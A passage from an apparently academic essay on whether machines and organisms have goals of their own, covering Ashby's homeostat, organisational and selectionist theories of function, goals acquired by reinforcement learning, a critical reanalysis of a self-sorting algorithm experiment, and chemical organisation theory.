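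An ordinary autopilot can't correct its own faulty connections. If a mechanic connects one the wrong way round, it responds to a small roll by rolling the plane further, and keeps doing so. Ashby argued that a homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll passed its limit, the homeostat would switch to other connections until one of them levelled the plane.

Ashby thought that living things adapt in the same way, and his first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature. If an experimenter releases dye grains over it, *Stentor* bends away, then briefly reverses the current of water that feeds it, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. It stops at whichever response gets rid of the grains. But Ashby's trial and error is blind, because each new attempt is no more likely to work than the last. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological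 Agency*, cites a 2019 study by Joseph Dexter and colleagues, which found that *Stentor* switches between its responses in a non-random order. Its search therefore seems less blind than the homeostat's, perhaps because selection favoured cells that first tried the responses that took the least effort.

Ashby chose the homeostat's goal when he set the limit at 45 degrees, though the machine found the means of reaching it. The limits stand for conditions that threaten an organism's survival, but the homeostat would keep switching, undamaged, even if its magnets stayed beyond them all night.

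### Taylor's objection

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (*Philosophy of Science*, October 1950), Richard Taylor disputed a 1943 paper that had called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful. He argued that the purpose of a servomechanism, a device that corrects its own movement by feedback, lies in the people who make and use it. On this view, the torpedo heads for the ship because a navy wants the ship sunk, and the torpedo has no goal of its own. Taylor also thought the 1943 definition of behaviour was too loose, because it implied that even a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it are moving.

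In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener argued that scientists have to judge purpose by what a thing does. They imagined a car following a man along a road, clearly trying to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or mechanical controls were steering. If scientists call an animal purposeful because of how it behaves, they should say the same of a machine that behaves the same way.

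In a rejoinder, Taylor noted that a person can know her purpose without watching her own behaviour. This is a fair point about people, and it suggests that purpose is more than a pattern of movement. But it doesn't help with bacteria, which presumably don't know their purposes at all.

The man on the road needs to know where the car is heading, and it doesn't matter to him who or what is steering. But the police would want to know whether there was a driver and, if not, who had set the controls. Rosenblueth and Wiener's answer explains how an observer can tell what a system's goal is, but it doesn't settle Taylor's question of whose goal it is.

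Taylor's answer can't be complete, though, because having a maker with a purpose doesn't always make a goal derived. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep. A collie that grows up in a city may still try to herd children in the park, even though nobody wants it to. The goal came from the breeders but now seems to belong to the dog. Anyone who accepts this has to say what the dog has that the torpedo lacks. Taylor could say that the dog has desires, but that would leave out bacteria and most other organisms that basal cognition researchers study.

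### Parts that make one another

The organisational account answers this question without referring to minds. Its supporters trace it to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1790 that the parts of an organism exist by means of one another. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living things "autopoietic", or self-making, because they produce their own components, including the boundary around them. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, connected this with energy. An expanding gas pushes a piston only if a cylinder confines it, so getting work out of energy requires a structure, and building a structure takes work. A cell uses its structures to do the work of building more of them, whereas an engine's cylinder has to be made in a factory.

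The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio made this more exact with the idea of closure. A constraint, in their sense, is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that replaces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it.

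A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes close enough together to work, and some of those enzymes make the fatty molecules that form the membrane. Both wear out, so each exists now because of what the other did a little earlier. A cell with this kind of closure still needs energy and raw materials from outside.

A thermostat's sensor and switch affect each other's states, but neither keeps the other in existence. If the owner turns the heating off in May, both parts will still be there in October. A cell can't survive being inactive for that long unless it freezes or forms a spore.

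A candle flame resembles a cell more than a thermostat does, because it keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and more heat turns it to vapour, which burns and gives off heat. But the flame doesn't make the wick, and it has no set of different parts that maintain one another. It also doesn't respond to its surroundings by burning more slowly or moving to another candle when the wax runs low. *E. coli* does respond when sugar runs low, and Moreno and Mossio reserve the word "agency" for this ability. The filaments that drive the cell towards food are among its constraints, and their work keeps the other constraints supplied.

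As Fulda explains their view, the goal of such a system is to maintain its whole organisation, and the conditions it needs to exist are the standards for its activity. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama apply the same idea to the heart. The liver, lungs and veins need the heart to pump at a certain rate to maintain themselves, and that rate varies with what the rest of the body is doing. A heart that beats too slowly fails to meet the body's current needs, regardless of what hearts did in earlier generations.

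The organisational account gives functions to some things that lack them on the selected-effects account. Swampman's heart has the function of pumping as soon as lightning creates him, because the rest of his body already depends on it. An enzyme that arises by mutation and feeds a starving bacterium has a function from the start. On this account, then, a history of selection is not part of what it is to have a goal, though supporters can still accept that selection made organisms so well organised. But the torpedo, the homeostat and today's machines don't have goals of their own on this account, because none of them produces its own parts.

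Fulda raises several objections to using continued existence as the standard. An animal may have the goal of eating an insect or cooling down slightly, and it won't die if it fails. The standard also leaves no room for doing something badly, because a system either meets it or is gone. A defender can reply that each meal contributes to survival even if no single meal is essential. But this doesn't cover the male marsupials that mate until they die, whose goal destroys the organisation it is supposed to maintain. Defenders can reasonably count reproduction as a way of maintaining the organisation across generations, but the system with the goal is then no longer the individual animal.

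Fulda also thinks the account gives the wrong kind of explanation. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, and right if it had jumped right. The cheetah's goal explains why it would have turned either way, but the fact that the chase helps keep it alive does not. Fulda recommends first identifying an agent by its flexible pursuit of an end, then looking for the closure that makes this possible. He compares agency to viscosity, since physicists use the same concepts to describe how honey, water and milk flow, even though they consist of different molecules. If agency resembles viscosity in this respect, it isn't obvious why a machine couldn't have it, although Fulda himself classes the goals of missiles and thermostats as derived.

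These objections are stronger against the claim that self-maintenance is the only goal than against the claim that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own. A chess player may need to be alive to want anything, even though checkmating her opponent doesn't help her survive. Defenders of this weaker claim still have to explain why a system must be alive to have a goal unrelated to survival.

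### Whose agency is it?

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein take the organisational account further. They are biologists at Tufts, like Levin, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency, and that when a machine seems to have it, the agency really belongs to the people who made the machine. In nature, they attribute agency only to cells and organisms made of cells. A virus doesn't qualify because it can't do anything for itself until it is inside a host cell.

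They apply this to current AI. An AI system can't maintain or reproduce itself, and people design its hardware. They think creating artificial agents is a less pressing problem than the harm AI may do, which they attribute entirely to the people who design and use it.

Their point about self-maintenance is strong against existing machines, but it doesn't show that a different kind is impossible to build. They rely on two further arguments to show that, one from history and one from materials.

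The first is that organisms are historical. A flame can appear spontaneously, whereas every organism comes from an earlier organism. But the first cell on Earth had no parent. If that meant it had no goals, it is hard to see how dividing could have given goals to its daughter cells. Soto and Sonnenschein could reply that agency built up gradually over many generations. But then the later cells presumably were organised differently from the first, and their organisation would explain their agency better than the number of their ancestors would.

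Soto and Sonnenschein argue that agency is inseparable from materials like a cell's DNA, proteins and membranes. A hammer can be wood or steel and do the same job, and a program can run on different computers, but they say nobody can separate a cell's functions from its materials in this way. Living cells do need materials that can build and rebuild one another at ordinary temperatures. Steel can't do that, which is a good reason to expect that a self-maintaining machine would be very hard to make out of steel. But it doesn't show that only the materials of known life could work.

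They also ask who would evaluate the success of an AI's actions, the supposed agent or its creator. This question is more useful than either argument. If Ashby had decided that the proper limit was 30 degrees instead of 45, a homeostat with a magnet at 40 degrees would have been failing, although nothing about it had changed. A bacterium that swims away from the only sugar in the dish will starve whatever anyone thinks of it. The bacterium's success has a standard that doesn't depend on an observer or a maker, and it is difficult to find one for the homeostat.

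### Machines that keep themselves going

If machines lack goals of their own because they don't maintain themselves, engineers could try to build machines that do. Sims defends this plan in *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022). He begins with the question "Whose goals?", which Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio asked in 2019 about machines that carry out orders even when doing so destroys them. Sims imagines a robot that correctly recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. The robot performs its task well, but the task matters only to its designers.

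Sims calls the missing property self-concern. A system has it if it tends to respond to disturbances by bringing about states that allow it to keep maintaining itself. This doesn't require beliefs or self-awareness. Sims looks for the features that produce self-concern in organisms and finds three that he considers necessary.

- The system takes in energy and uses it to maintain its boundary and produce its own parts.
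- The parts of its body that meet the outside world carry information about the system's internal state as well as about its surroundings.
- It consists of systems within systems, which share a common fate to some degree.

He thinks machines could have these features without copying the chemistry of life, as long as they do something similar in function. He says only that genuine self-concern might "perhaps" emerge.

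A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but its existence doesn't depend on doing so. If the battery goes flat in the middle of the carpet, the vacuum cleaner just sits there until somebody carries it to the dock. An engineer could make a thermostat's existence depend on how well it did its job by adding a fuse that burns out all its circuits if the room leaves the range of 18 to 22 degrees. Yet it would be odd to say that the fuse had turned the householder's goal into the thermostat's own. According to the organisational account, this is because the thermostat's parts still don't make or repair one another. Engineers who want to give a machine its own goals would therefore need to build something that constantly rebuilds itself, rather than something that is merely fragile.

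If the engineers succeeded, the machine's goal of keeping itself going would be its own by the organisational account, even though they had planned it, much as the collie's herding is its own although shepherds bred it to herd. Soto and Sonnenschein's only remaining grounds for denying it agency would be its history and its materials, which are their weaker arguments.

### Habits

A system may maintain more than its body. Barandiaran and Rama argue that patterns of behaviour can also sustain themselves and have standards of their own. They compare a habit to a riverbed. Water runs where the bed is deepest and carves it deeper, so more water runs there. Similarly, each time a person bites her nails, she strengthens the brain connections that make her bite them again.

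On this view, a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, because it keeps itself going and nothing else depends on it. An identity arises only when many habits support one another. A pianist's fingering, for example, depends on how she sits, and both depend on her practising every day. If she starts to slouch, her fingering suffers and practice becomes less rewarding, so the slouch is a mistake by the standard of the whole web of habits.

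Not everything in such a web is directed at a goal, so Barandiaran and Rama set three minimal requirements for goal-directedness. The system has to start an action in relation to a goal. It has to adjust the action to disturbances, or switch to another way of reaching the goal. And it has to end the action in a way that makes sense, by recognising success and moving on, persisting, or giving up. Their main example comes from a well-known psychological test in which a baby repeatedly finds a toy at place A, then watches an experimenter hide it at place B, and still reaches for A. The baby is pursuing the goal of getting the toy, but makes a mistake because its established habit of reaching for A conflicts with that goal.

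Nobody's life depends on finding the toy, so this approach explains goals that have little to do with survival better than an appeal to metabolism does. It may also make it easier for a machine to have goals of its own. In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran described a simulated robot whose patterns of movement grew stronger each time it repeated them. A web of such habits would be much easier to build than a machine that manufactures its own parts.

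However, Barandiaran and Rama describe the organisation of behaviour as analogous to that of the living body, and they also say that the body supports it and that it contributes to the body. It isn't clear that the analogy would hold without this support. An animal's unused habits fade as connections in its brain weaken, so it has to keep acting to keep them. A robot's habits could be stored in a file and last for years with the power off. Engineers could make the stored patterns fade too, but this might only repeat the trick with the fuse. It would be more convincing if the robot also used its habits to maintain the conditions they all depended on.

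### Origin, composition and organisation

Levin argues that people should stop sorting things into machines and organisms before testing them. In *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, a talk at the Oxford Robotics Institute, he places all systems on a continuum according to how someone can change what they do. At one end are systems that someone can change only by rewiring the hardware. Next come systems that respond to the methods of control theory, as a thermostat does when someone changes its setting. Then come systems that can learn from rewards and punishments, and finally those that respond to reasons. He says that nobody can tell from a "philosophical armchair" where a system belongs, and that experiments often give surprising results.

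This is good advice about abilities, because a system's origin and composition are poor guides to what it can do. Ashby's glass fibre is a small example of how much an experimenter can learn by trying something the designer did not expect. But a system's place on Levin's continuum doesn't determine who owns its goals. A program that learns from rewards would rank near a rat, and Soto and Sonnenschein would still say that its agency belonged to its makers.

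The organisational account also withstands Levin's criticism better than Soto and Sonnenschein's version does. Closure concerns how the parts of a system currently depend on one another, not where the system came from or what it is made of. An experimenter can investigate this dependence by stopping one part and seeing whether the others decay. Levin could accept the result and still ask why it should decide whether the system has goals. Defenders would answer that closure gives a system a standard of success that nobody outside it has to supply.

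### Goals from training

Learning machines are a harder case, because their designers choose how the machines learn but often not what they end up doing. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2022 that one kind of training, reinforcement learning, can give a machine goals. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and changes its settings so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In supervised learning, the program gets the right answer to each example and changes its settings to bring its own answers closer to the right ones.

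Programs trained by supervised learning and programs trained by reinforcement learning both learn to give particular responses to particular inputs. Butlin notes that this would make both of them agents by criteria that Fred Dretske proposed for animals. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the consequences of those responses. A program that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs will see the same next photograph however it labels the current one, whereas a program that steers a robot affects what the robot's camera will show next and can learn to use that effect.

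Suppose the robot gets 1 point for picking up a ball beside it, or 10 points for a ball that it can reach only two steps later, and that going for one means losing the other. Programs of this kind often aim for a discounted total,

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the distant ball is worth 0.81 × 10, or 8.1 points, so the program learns to pass the nearby one. A program trained only to copy the right response to each picture might do the same, but what the movement led to would have played no part in its training. The reinforcement learner passes the nearby ball because doing so in the past led to more points. This explanation has the same form as Larry Wright's explanation of the heart, which is there because of what hearts have done.

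Training can produce a goal that nobody chose, even when the designers chose the rewards. Suppose engineers train a robot to find its charger in a building where the charger always stands at the brightest end of the corridor. The robot might learn to head for the light. If it does, it will go the wrong way when the engineers move the charger to the dark end. In the cybernetic sense, its goal is the light, which its designers never wanted. A selectionist could answer that training favoured the behaviour because it got the robot to the charger, so that is still what the behaviour is for, and the robot is making a mistake, like an insect that lays its eggs on a car bonnet. On either view, the designers' wishes alone don't determine what the robot pursues.

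Whether training is a new route to goals or another form of selection depends on how broadly one defines "selection". Unlike natural selection, training doesn't need reproduction or inheritance, and many methods repeatedly make small adjustments to one set of numbers instead of keeping some variants and discarding others. But training does make behaviours more common because of their effects, and some selectionists think this is what matters. The philosopher Justin Garson, for example, holds that functions can come from differences in how long competing things last, even if none of them reproduce, as when some connections in a brain survive and others disappear.

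A selectionist who accepts training as selection can keep the constitutive claim. But the claim then has little to do with evolution, because engineers can quickly supply the required history. On this broad version, the homeostat may also have goals, since its present connections are there because they kept the magnets within limits when others did not. Garson could exclude it because it goes through its settings one at a time and they don't compete as members of a population. Someone who rejects training as selection must instead explain why a rat's learned habit of pressing a lever can have a function when a robot's cannot. Ruth Millikan could answer that natural selection produced the rat's learning mechanism, whereas engineers produced the robot's, so the robot's habit has only a derived function.

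The organisational account implies that a trained program has no more of a goal of its own than a thermostat has, however well it learns. The program's settings stay the same when the power is off, and nothing it does is needed to keep them in existence. Swampman does have goals on this account, whereas the other theory implies the reverse in both cases.

| System | A goal in the cybernetic sense? | A function or goal from selection? | A goal of its own by the organisational account? |
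|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Only one derived from its makers | No |
| Homeostat | Yes | Only a derived one, unless trial and error in one machine counts as selection | No |
| Program trained by reinforcement | Yes | Yes, if training counts as selection | No |
| Swampman | Yes | No, at least until he learns something | Yes |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No test of behaviour could settle this disagreement, because the two theories explain different things. Selectionists ask why a system does what it does, and training answers that question well. Organisational theorists ask to whom the system's success matters. When the robot reaches the bright end of the corridor and finds no charger, the failure matters to its engineers, but it is hard to say what the robot has lost. Organisational theorists therefore seem to have the better case that existing machines do not have goals of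 their own. Butlin is persuasive, however, on the narrower point that a machine can acquire a goal nobody gave it on purpose.

Training still doesn't show that goals can arise without design or selection. In his Oxford talk, Levin says computer scientists usually trace a system's motivations to a designed algorithm, learning from rewards, an evolutionary algorithm, or the physics of the machine's body. He doubts that these are enough. The homeostat and the trained robot don't support his doubt, because design and learning account for what they do. Better evidence would be a machine that reliably headed for an end state that nobody had programmed, rewarded or selected.

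## What did the sorting-algorithm experiment show?

Sorting algorithms put a list of numbers in order, and programmers have used the simplest ones for decades. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, reported that versions of these algorithms show behaviors that nobody programmed into them. If one of those behaviors were goal-directed, it would be better evidence for the origin thesis than the homeostat or a trained robot, whose goals come from design or training.

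Levin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wanted such a simple system because critics can always attribute surprising behavior in living tissue to a mechanism biologists haven't found yet. A sorting program is only a few lines long, so it has no room for an unknown mechanism. The study also treats sorting as a model of how an embryo arranges its organs from head to tail, with each number standing for a cell.

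### Numbers that sort themselves

In an ordinary sorting program, one controller goes through the whole list and swaps numbers that are in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues adapted three standard sorting methods by removing the controller and giving each number its own copy of a local rule.

- Bubble sort: a number swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller.
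- Insertion sort: a number swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- Selection sort: each number has a target position, which starts at the far left. It swaps with the number in that position if that number is larger. If that number is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

The experiment measured progress by "sortedness", roughly the percentage of numbers larger than the number on their left. The first number counts as correct because it has nothing on its left.

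1. The array starts as 2 4 1 3. Only the 1 is smaller than the number on its left, so sortedness is 75 per cent.
2. The 4 and the 1 are the only neighbours in the wrong order. They swap, which gives 2 1 4 3, and sortedness falls to 50 per cent.
3. The 2 and the 1 swap, which gives 1 2 4 3 and brings sortedness back to 75 per cent.
4. The 4 and the 3 swap, and the array is in order.

Now suppose the 3 is "frozen", which is how Zhang and colleagues represent a damaged cell. They used two kinds of frozen number. One kind never starts a swap, but other numbers can still move it, so the 4 swaps with the 3 and the array still ends up in order. The other kind can't move at all, so the array stops at 1 2 4 3.

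The full experiments used arrays of 100 numbers and repeated each test 100 times. With frozen numbers of either kind, all three local versions left fewer errors (numbers smaller than the one on their left) on average than the standard programs. The best local version depended on the kind of frozen number.

| Local rule and kind of frozen number | Errors with 1 frozen | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
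| Bubble sort, movable by others | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection sort, movable by others | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble sort, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection sort, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

Several of these figures follow from the rules. In bubble sort, either of two neighbours can start a swap, so a pair in the wrong order needs only one working member to be corrected. With a single frozen number in the array, every pair has at least one working member, so there are no errors if other numbers can move the frozen one.

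An immovable number acts as a wall in bubble sort, because numbers that swap only with their neighbours can't get past it. The two sides sort themselves separately. This usually leaves a number that is too large just before the wall and one that is too small just after it. If the frozen number is in position *p*, it avoids an error on its left only if it is the largest of the first *p* numbers, which has a probability of 1/*p*. Averaging over all 100 positions and counting both sides gives an expected number of errors of

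2 × (1 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)/100) ≈ 1.90

which is very close to the 1.91 in the experiment. Selection sort swaps numbers at a distance, so it can reach across the wall. The rest of the array ends up in order, and the frozen number causes one error unless it happens to be in the right place already.

The local versions therefore cope better with damage, which could be useful to engineers, but they weren't always more efficient. Local bubble and insertion sort needed about as many swaps as their standard versions, and fewer total steps when comparisons were counted too. Local selection sort needed 11 times as many swaps as its standard version.

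### Going backwards

Zhang and colleagues were more interested in step 2 of the example, where sortedness fell before it rose. They call this "delayed gratification" and, following the psychologist William James, treat it as a sign of intelligence. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood will keep pressing against it, whereas Romeo would walk away from Juliet for a while if he had to in order to get around a wall between them.

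Their index of delayed gratification is the gain in sortedness after a drop minus the drop itself, all divided by the drop. In the example, sortedness fell by 25 points and then rose by 50, so the index is 1. For local bubble sort, the average index was 0.24 with no frozen numbers, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For local insertion sort, the average rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

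They argue that this rise is important because random wandering also produces some backtracking, but backtracking that increases when there are obstacles looks more like a response to them. They also point out that none of the rules checks whether the array is becoming more orderly, and suggest that this may be an advantage. The short array, 2 4 1 3, supports this suggestion. Its only available swap lowers sortedness, so a program that refused every such swap could never sort it.

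But whether the array went backwards depends on how one measures its progress. Another common measure counts every pair of numbers in the wrong order, including pairs that aren't neighbours. In 2 4 1 3 there are three such pairs: 2 and 1, 4 and 1, and 4 and 3. The first swap leaves two, the next leaves one, and the last leaves none. Whenever two neighbours in the wrong order swap places, this count falls by exactly one, because the swap doesn't change the order of any other pair. Local bubble and insertion sort make only swaps of this kind, with or without frozen numbers, so by this measure they never move the array backwards.

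The rise in the index is also hard to interpret. Because the index divides by the size of the drop, it can go up when drops become smaller or recoveries larger, even if the array doesn't go backwards more often. The rise shows that frozen numbers change the path the array takes, but not that the array finds a way round them. In bubble sort, numbers either push a frozen number aside or never get past it. Selection sort does get past immovable numbers, but its backtracking had no clear relation to the number of obstacles.

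Standard bubble and insertion sort showed the same upward trend, so the trend doesn't depend on giving each number its own rule. The rules involve no chance, as Zhang and colleagues stress, but each number ran as a separate thread, and a computer may run threads in a different order each time.

### Numbers that cluster

The result that has attracted the most attention came from mixing two rules in one array. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each number one of two rules, such as bubble sort or selection sort. These mixed arrays still sorted themselves completely. The researchers then measured how often neighbouring numbers followed the same rule. This was about half the time at the start, because the rules were assigned at random, and about half again at the end, because the final order depends only on the size of the numbers. In between, it rose well above half, although no rule refers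 to which rule a number or its neighbour is following.

Besides half, the peaks can be compared with those from a control. Zhang and colleagues ran arrays in which the two supposed rules were the same, and the peaks were also above half.

| Pair of rules | Average swaps when each sorts alone | Peak in mixed arrays | Peak in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 2,449 and 1,096 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
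| Selection and insertion | 1,096 and 2,483 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Bubble and insertion | 2,449 and 2,483 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

A control can peak above half by chance. Even in a random arrangement of 100 items, the share of matching neighbours varies by about 0.05 either way, and the peak of a long run will usually be one of the larger variations. The preprint is inconsistent about the size of the effect. The peaks in its text match the table, but the graph's caption has the clustering peaking at 60 per cent and the control staying close to 50. If the peaks in the table are the right comparison, the clustering is between 0.04 and 0.12 above what identical rules produce, which is much smaller than the gap between 0.72 and 0.5. The effect is probably still real, because with 100 runs of each kind even a difference of 0.04 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

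Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple explanation based on the rules working at different speeds. Numbers that follow the faster rule reach roughly the right places first and end up next to one another. The slower numbers then catch up and separate them. Fast runners in a marathon similarly end up near one another without trying to.

A small example shows how this could happen. In the array 4 3 2 1, suppose the odd numbers follow selection sort and the even numbers follow bubble sort, so no two neighbours share a rule. If the 1 acts first, it swaps with the 4 at the far left, and the array becomes 1 3 2 4. The two selection-sort numbers are now side by side, as are the two bubble-sort numbers. Then the 2 swaps with the 3, which puts the array in order, and the rules alternate again. The numbers clustered because selection sort let the 1 jump three places at once, while bubble sort moves a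 number only one place at a time.

If differences in speed explain the clustering, it should be strong when selection sort is one of the pair and weak when bubble and insertion sort are mixed, because those two need almost the same number of swaps. The differences in the table fit this, and so do the results of a further experiment in which the arrays contained ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. Equal numbers can stay in any order, so sorting these arrays doesn't have to break up the clusters. In the two mixes with selection sort, clustering lasted until the end. In the mix of bubble and insertion sort, it peaked at 0.63 only 13 per cent of the way through. Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in speed can explain the clustering.

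They had hoped that repeated values would also show how far clustering could go when sorting no longer opposed it. But peak clustering hardly changed, rising from 0.69 to 0.71 when selection sort was paired with insertion sort and falling slightly for the other two pairs.

### Levin's reading

Levin draws a much larger conclusion, saying on the Fridman podcast that some of the most interesting things artificial systems do happen "in spite of the algorithm" rather than because of it. On this view, the algorithm forces the array to sort, and the array also clusters where the algorithm leaves it free to. StationLM's summary of the interview, *Lex Fridman Podcast*, lists this topic as "intrinsic motivation in algorithms". In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake rather than for a reward. Levin thinks language models may also do things their algorithms don't make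 them do, and that what they say could distract people from noticing.

Zhang and colleagues are more restrained in places, writing that there is "no magic" here and that everything the arrays do follows from the rules in some way. But they also describe numbers with the same rule as acting as if they had a strong affinity for one another, and count this tendency as part of each number's behavioural character.

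In a recorded discussion on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Levin asked whether the numbers might cluster because neighbours with the same rule are more predictable. Goldstein suggested that the whole array might be moving towards a state that takes fewer words to describe, since "the first five follow bubble sort" is shorter than listing five entries separately. Friston is a neuroscientist known for the free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as if they were minimising surprise. He replied that the array could be interpreted in terms of inference and purpose, but didn't have to be, and that nobody needs such an interpretation to simulate how a protein folds. The interpretation is weak support for the array having a goal, because a description that applies to everything that organises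 itself can't show that a sorting array has a goal and a folding protein doesn't.

Researchers could test Levin's suggestion about predictability against the speed explanation. They could give every number the same rule but let half of them act only every second turn. If speed is the cause, the fast numbers should cluster even though all the neighbours are equally predictable. In a second test, they could mix two very different rules adjusted to work at the same speed, and clustering would then count in favour of Levin's idea.

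Critics have objected to how Levin presents the study. Brett Hall devoted an episode of his podcast ToKCast to it, *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026), and considers it quite a departure from Levin's interesting work on worms. Some listeners object that a sorting method in which every number follows its own rule is no longer the method students have studied for decades, and that it belongs with simulations such as John Conway's Game of Life (1970), in which simple local rules produce unexpected patterns.

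This objection is right about the clustering. A standard program has one controller and one rule, so it can't contain a mixture, and nobody could have seen clustering in it. Zhang and colleagues also say that the mixed experiment is impossible in the classic version. But the objection doesn't apply to the backtracking, which the standard programs also showed. It also doesn't settle whether the new method has goals, because a different algorithm could have them too.

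No independent group appears to have published a replication. An unaffiliated web page, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, lets visitors watch arrays sort themselves, but it doesn't check the measurements. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so a replication should take little effort.

### Unprogrammed behaviour and unprogrammed goals

An unprogrammed behaviour is anything a program does that its instructions don't mention, and the clustering is a clear example. An unprogrammed goal would have to be an end state that nobody wrote into the program but that the program restores, or reaches by another route, when something interferes.

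Zhang and colleagues use the word "goal" in its cybernetic sense, which is based on correcting errors. That fits badly with their description of the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", by which they mean that no instruction checks whether a swap has worked. But the sorting process as a whole is a closed loop that runs through the array, much as the swimming of *E. coli* forms a loop through the water around it. If a swap fails, the two numbers are still in the wrong order, and the next comparison triggers another attempt. The swapping stops when every pair is in order.

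The sorting can therefore reasonably be called a goal in the cybernetic sense, but programmers built it in. The clustering was not programmed, but the rules never compare one number's rule with its neighbour's, so the array has no obvious way to detect or correct a lack of clustering. The study would support the origin thesis only if it produced a behaviour that was both unprogrammed and self-correcting, and so far it has not.

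By Levin's own standard, the experiment doesn't establish that clustering is a goal. He told Fridman that watching a system do something isn't enough to show that it is the system's goal, and that an experimenter has to put a barrier in the way and see what happens. The frozen numbers were barriers to sorting, but Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that put a barrier in the way of clustering.

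The researchers argue that the clustering seems to "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69, instead of simply increasing as far as it can. A repeatable figure is not enough to show this. In another of their experiments, half the numbers followed a rule for ascending order and half followed a rule for descending order. These mixes settled at an average sortedness of 42.5, 73.7 or 38.3 per cent, depending on the pair of rules. Neither rule was directed at any of those figures. The arrays settled there because each rule kept the other from making further progress.

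We can test the clustering without a computer. If an array with repeated values has finished sorting and still contains clusters, we can swap equal numbers that follow different rules until the clusters are gone. The array is still in order, and none of the three rules swaps equal numbers, so the clusters should not re-form.

The result is less obvious while an array is still sorting. An experimenter could wait until clustering peaked, scatter the rules among equal numbers in the same way, and see whether the clusters came back. The experimenter could also start some arrays with the two rules completely separated. If 0.69 is a target, clustering should fall to about that level from above as well as rise to it from below.

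The clusters might return only because fast numbers were still overtaking slow ones, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with the two rules made equally fast. If the clusters then failed to return, they would be a side effect of speed. But if they still returned, through a different sequence of swaps, the array would be reaching the same state by different means, and it would be hard to deny that it had a goal, in the cybernetic sense, that nobody had given it.

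## Can goal-directed systems arise from random beginnings?

Programmers wrote the rules that the sorting arrays followed, so even an unexpected goal there would have depended partly on people. The first living things had no programmers, and natural selection can't fully explain them either, because it works only on things that already last or copy themselves. Something must have begun to last or copy itself before selection could start. If that something also pursued a goal, then selection and its products are not the only sources of goals.

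CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a project description from a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a similar point about survival. Evolution explains how organisms came to seek food or warmth as a means of survival. But this explanation assumes that some systems already tended to keep themselves going.

### Goals as attractors

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics at the same university, proposes in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) that a goal is a kind of attractor. In the mathematics of change, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside it and returns after a small push, but a push over the rim takes it out of the basin.

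Heylighen counts an attractor as a goal only if it is far from equilibrium, so that the system has to keep using energy to stay there. This excludes the marble. It also excludes a pendulum returning to rest, which Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives as a clear case of a system without a goal. Critics say attractors are still too common to count as goals.

In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) show how such states could arise in networks of chemical reactions. They call a set of substances closed if reactions among its members produce nothing outside the set. A set is self-maintaining if all of those reactions can run, in suitable proportions, without a net loss of any member. A set with both properties is an "organisation".

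Suppose a mixture contains three substances and three reactions:

*a* → *b*, *b* → *c*, *c* → *b*

The whole set is closed, but every *a* that turns into *b* is permanently lost. The mixture therefore shrinks to *b* and *c*, which keep turning into each other. These two form an organisation, which the mixture reached without selection.

That network lasts, but it doesn't keep anything at a particular level. Another of their examples does. It starts with two substances that turn into each other, *a* → *b* at a rate set by *k*₁ and *b* → *a* at a rate set by *k*₂. They settle when the two conversions balance, which makes the ratio of *b* to *a* equal to *k*₁/*k*₂. Now add a third substance, *x*, which *b* produces and *a* destroys, without any loss of *a* or *b*. The amount of *x* changes according to

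d*x*/d*t* = *k*₄ × *b* − *k*₃ × *a* × *x*

and it stops changing when *x* = (*k*₁ × *k*₄)/(*k*₂ × *k*₃). The amounts of *a* and *b* have dropped out of the answer.

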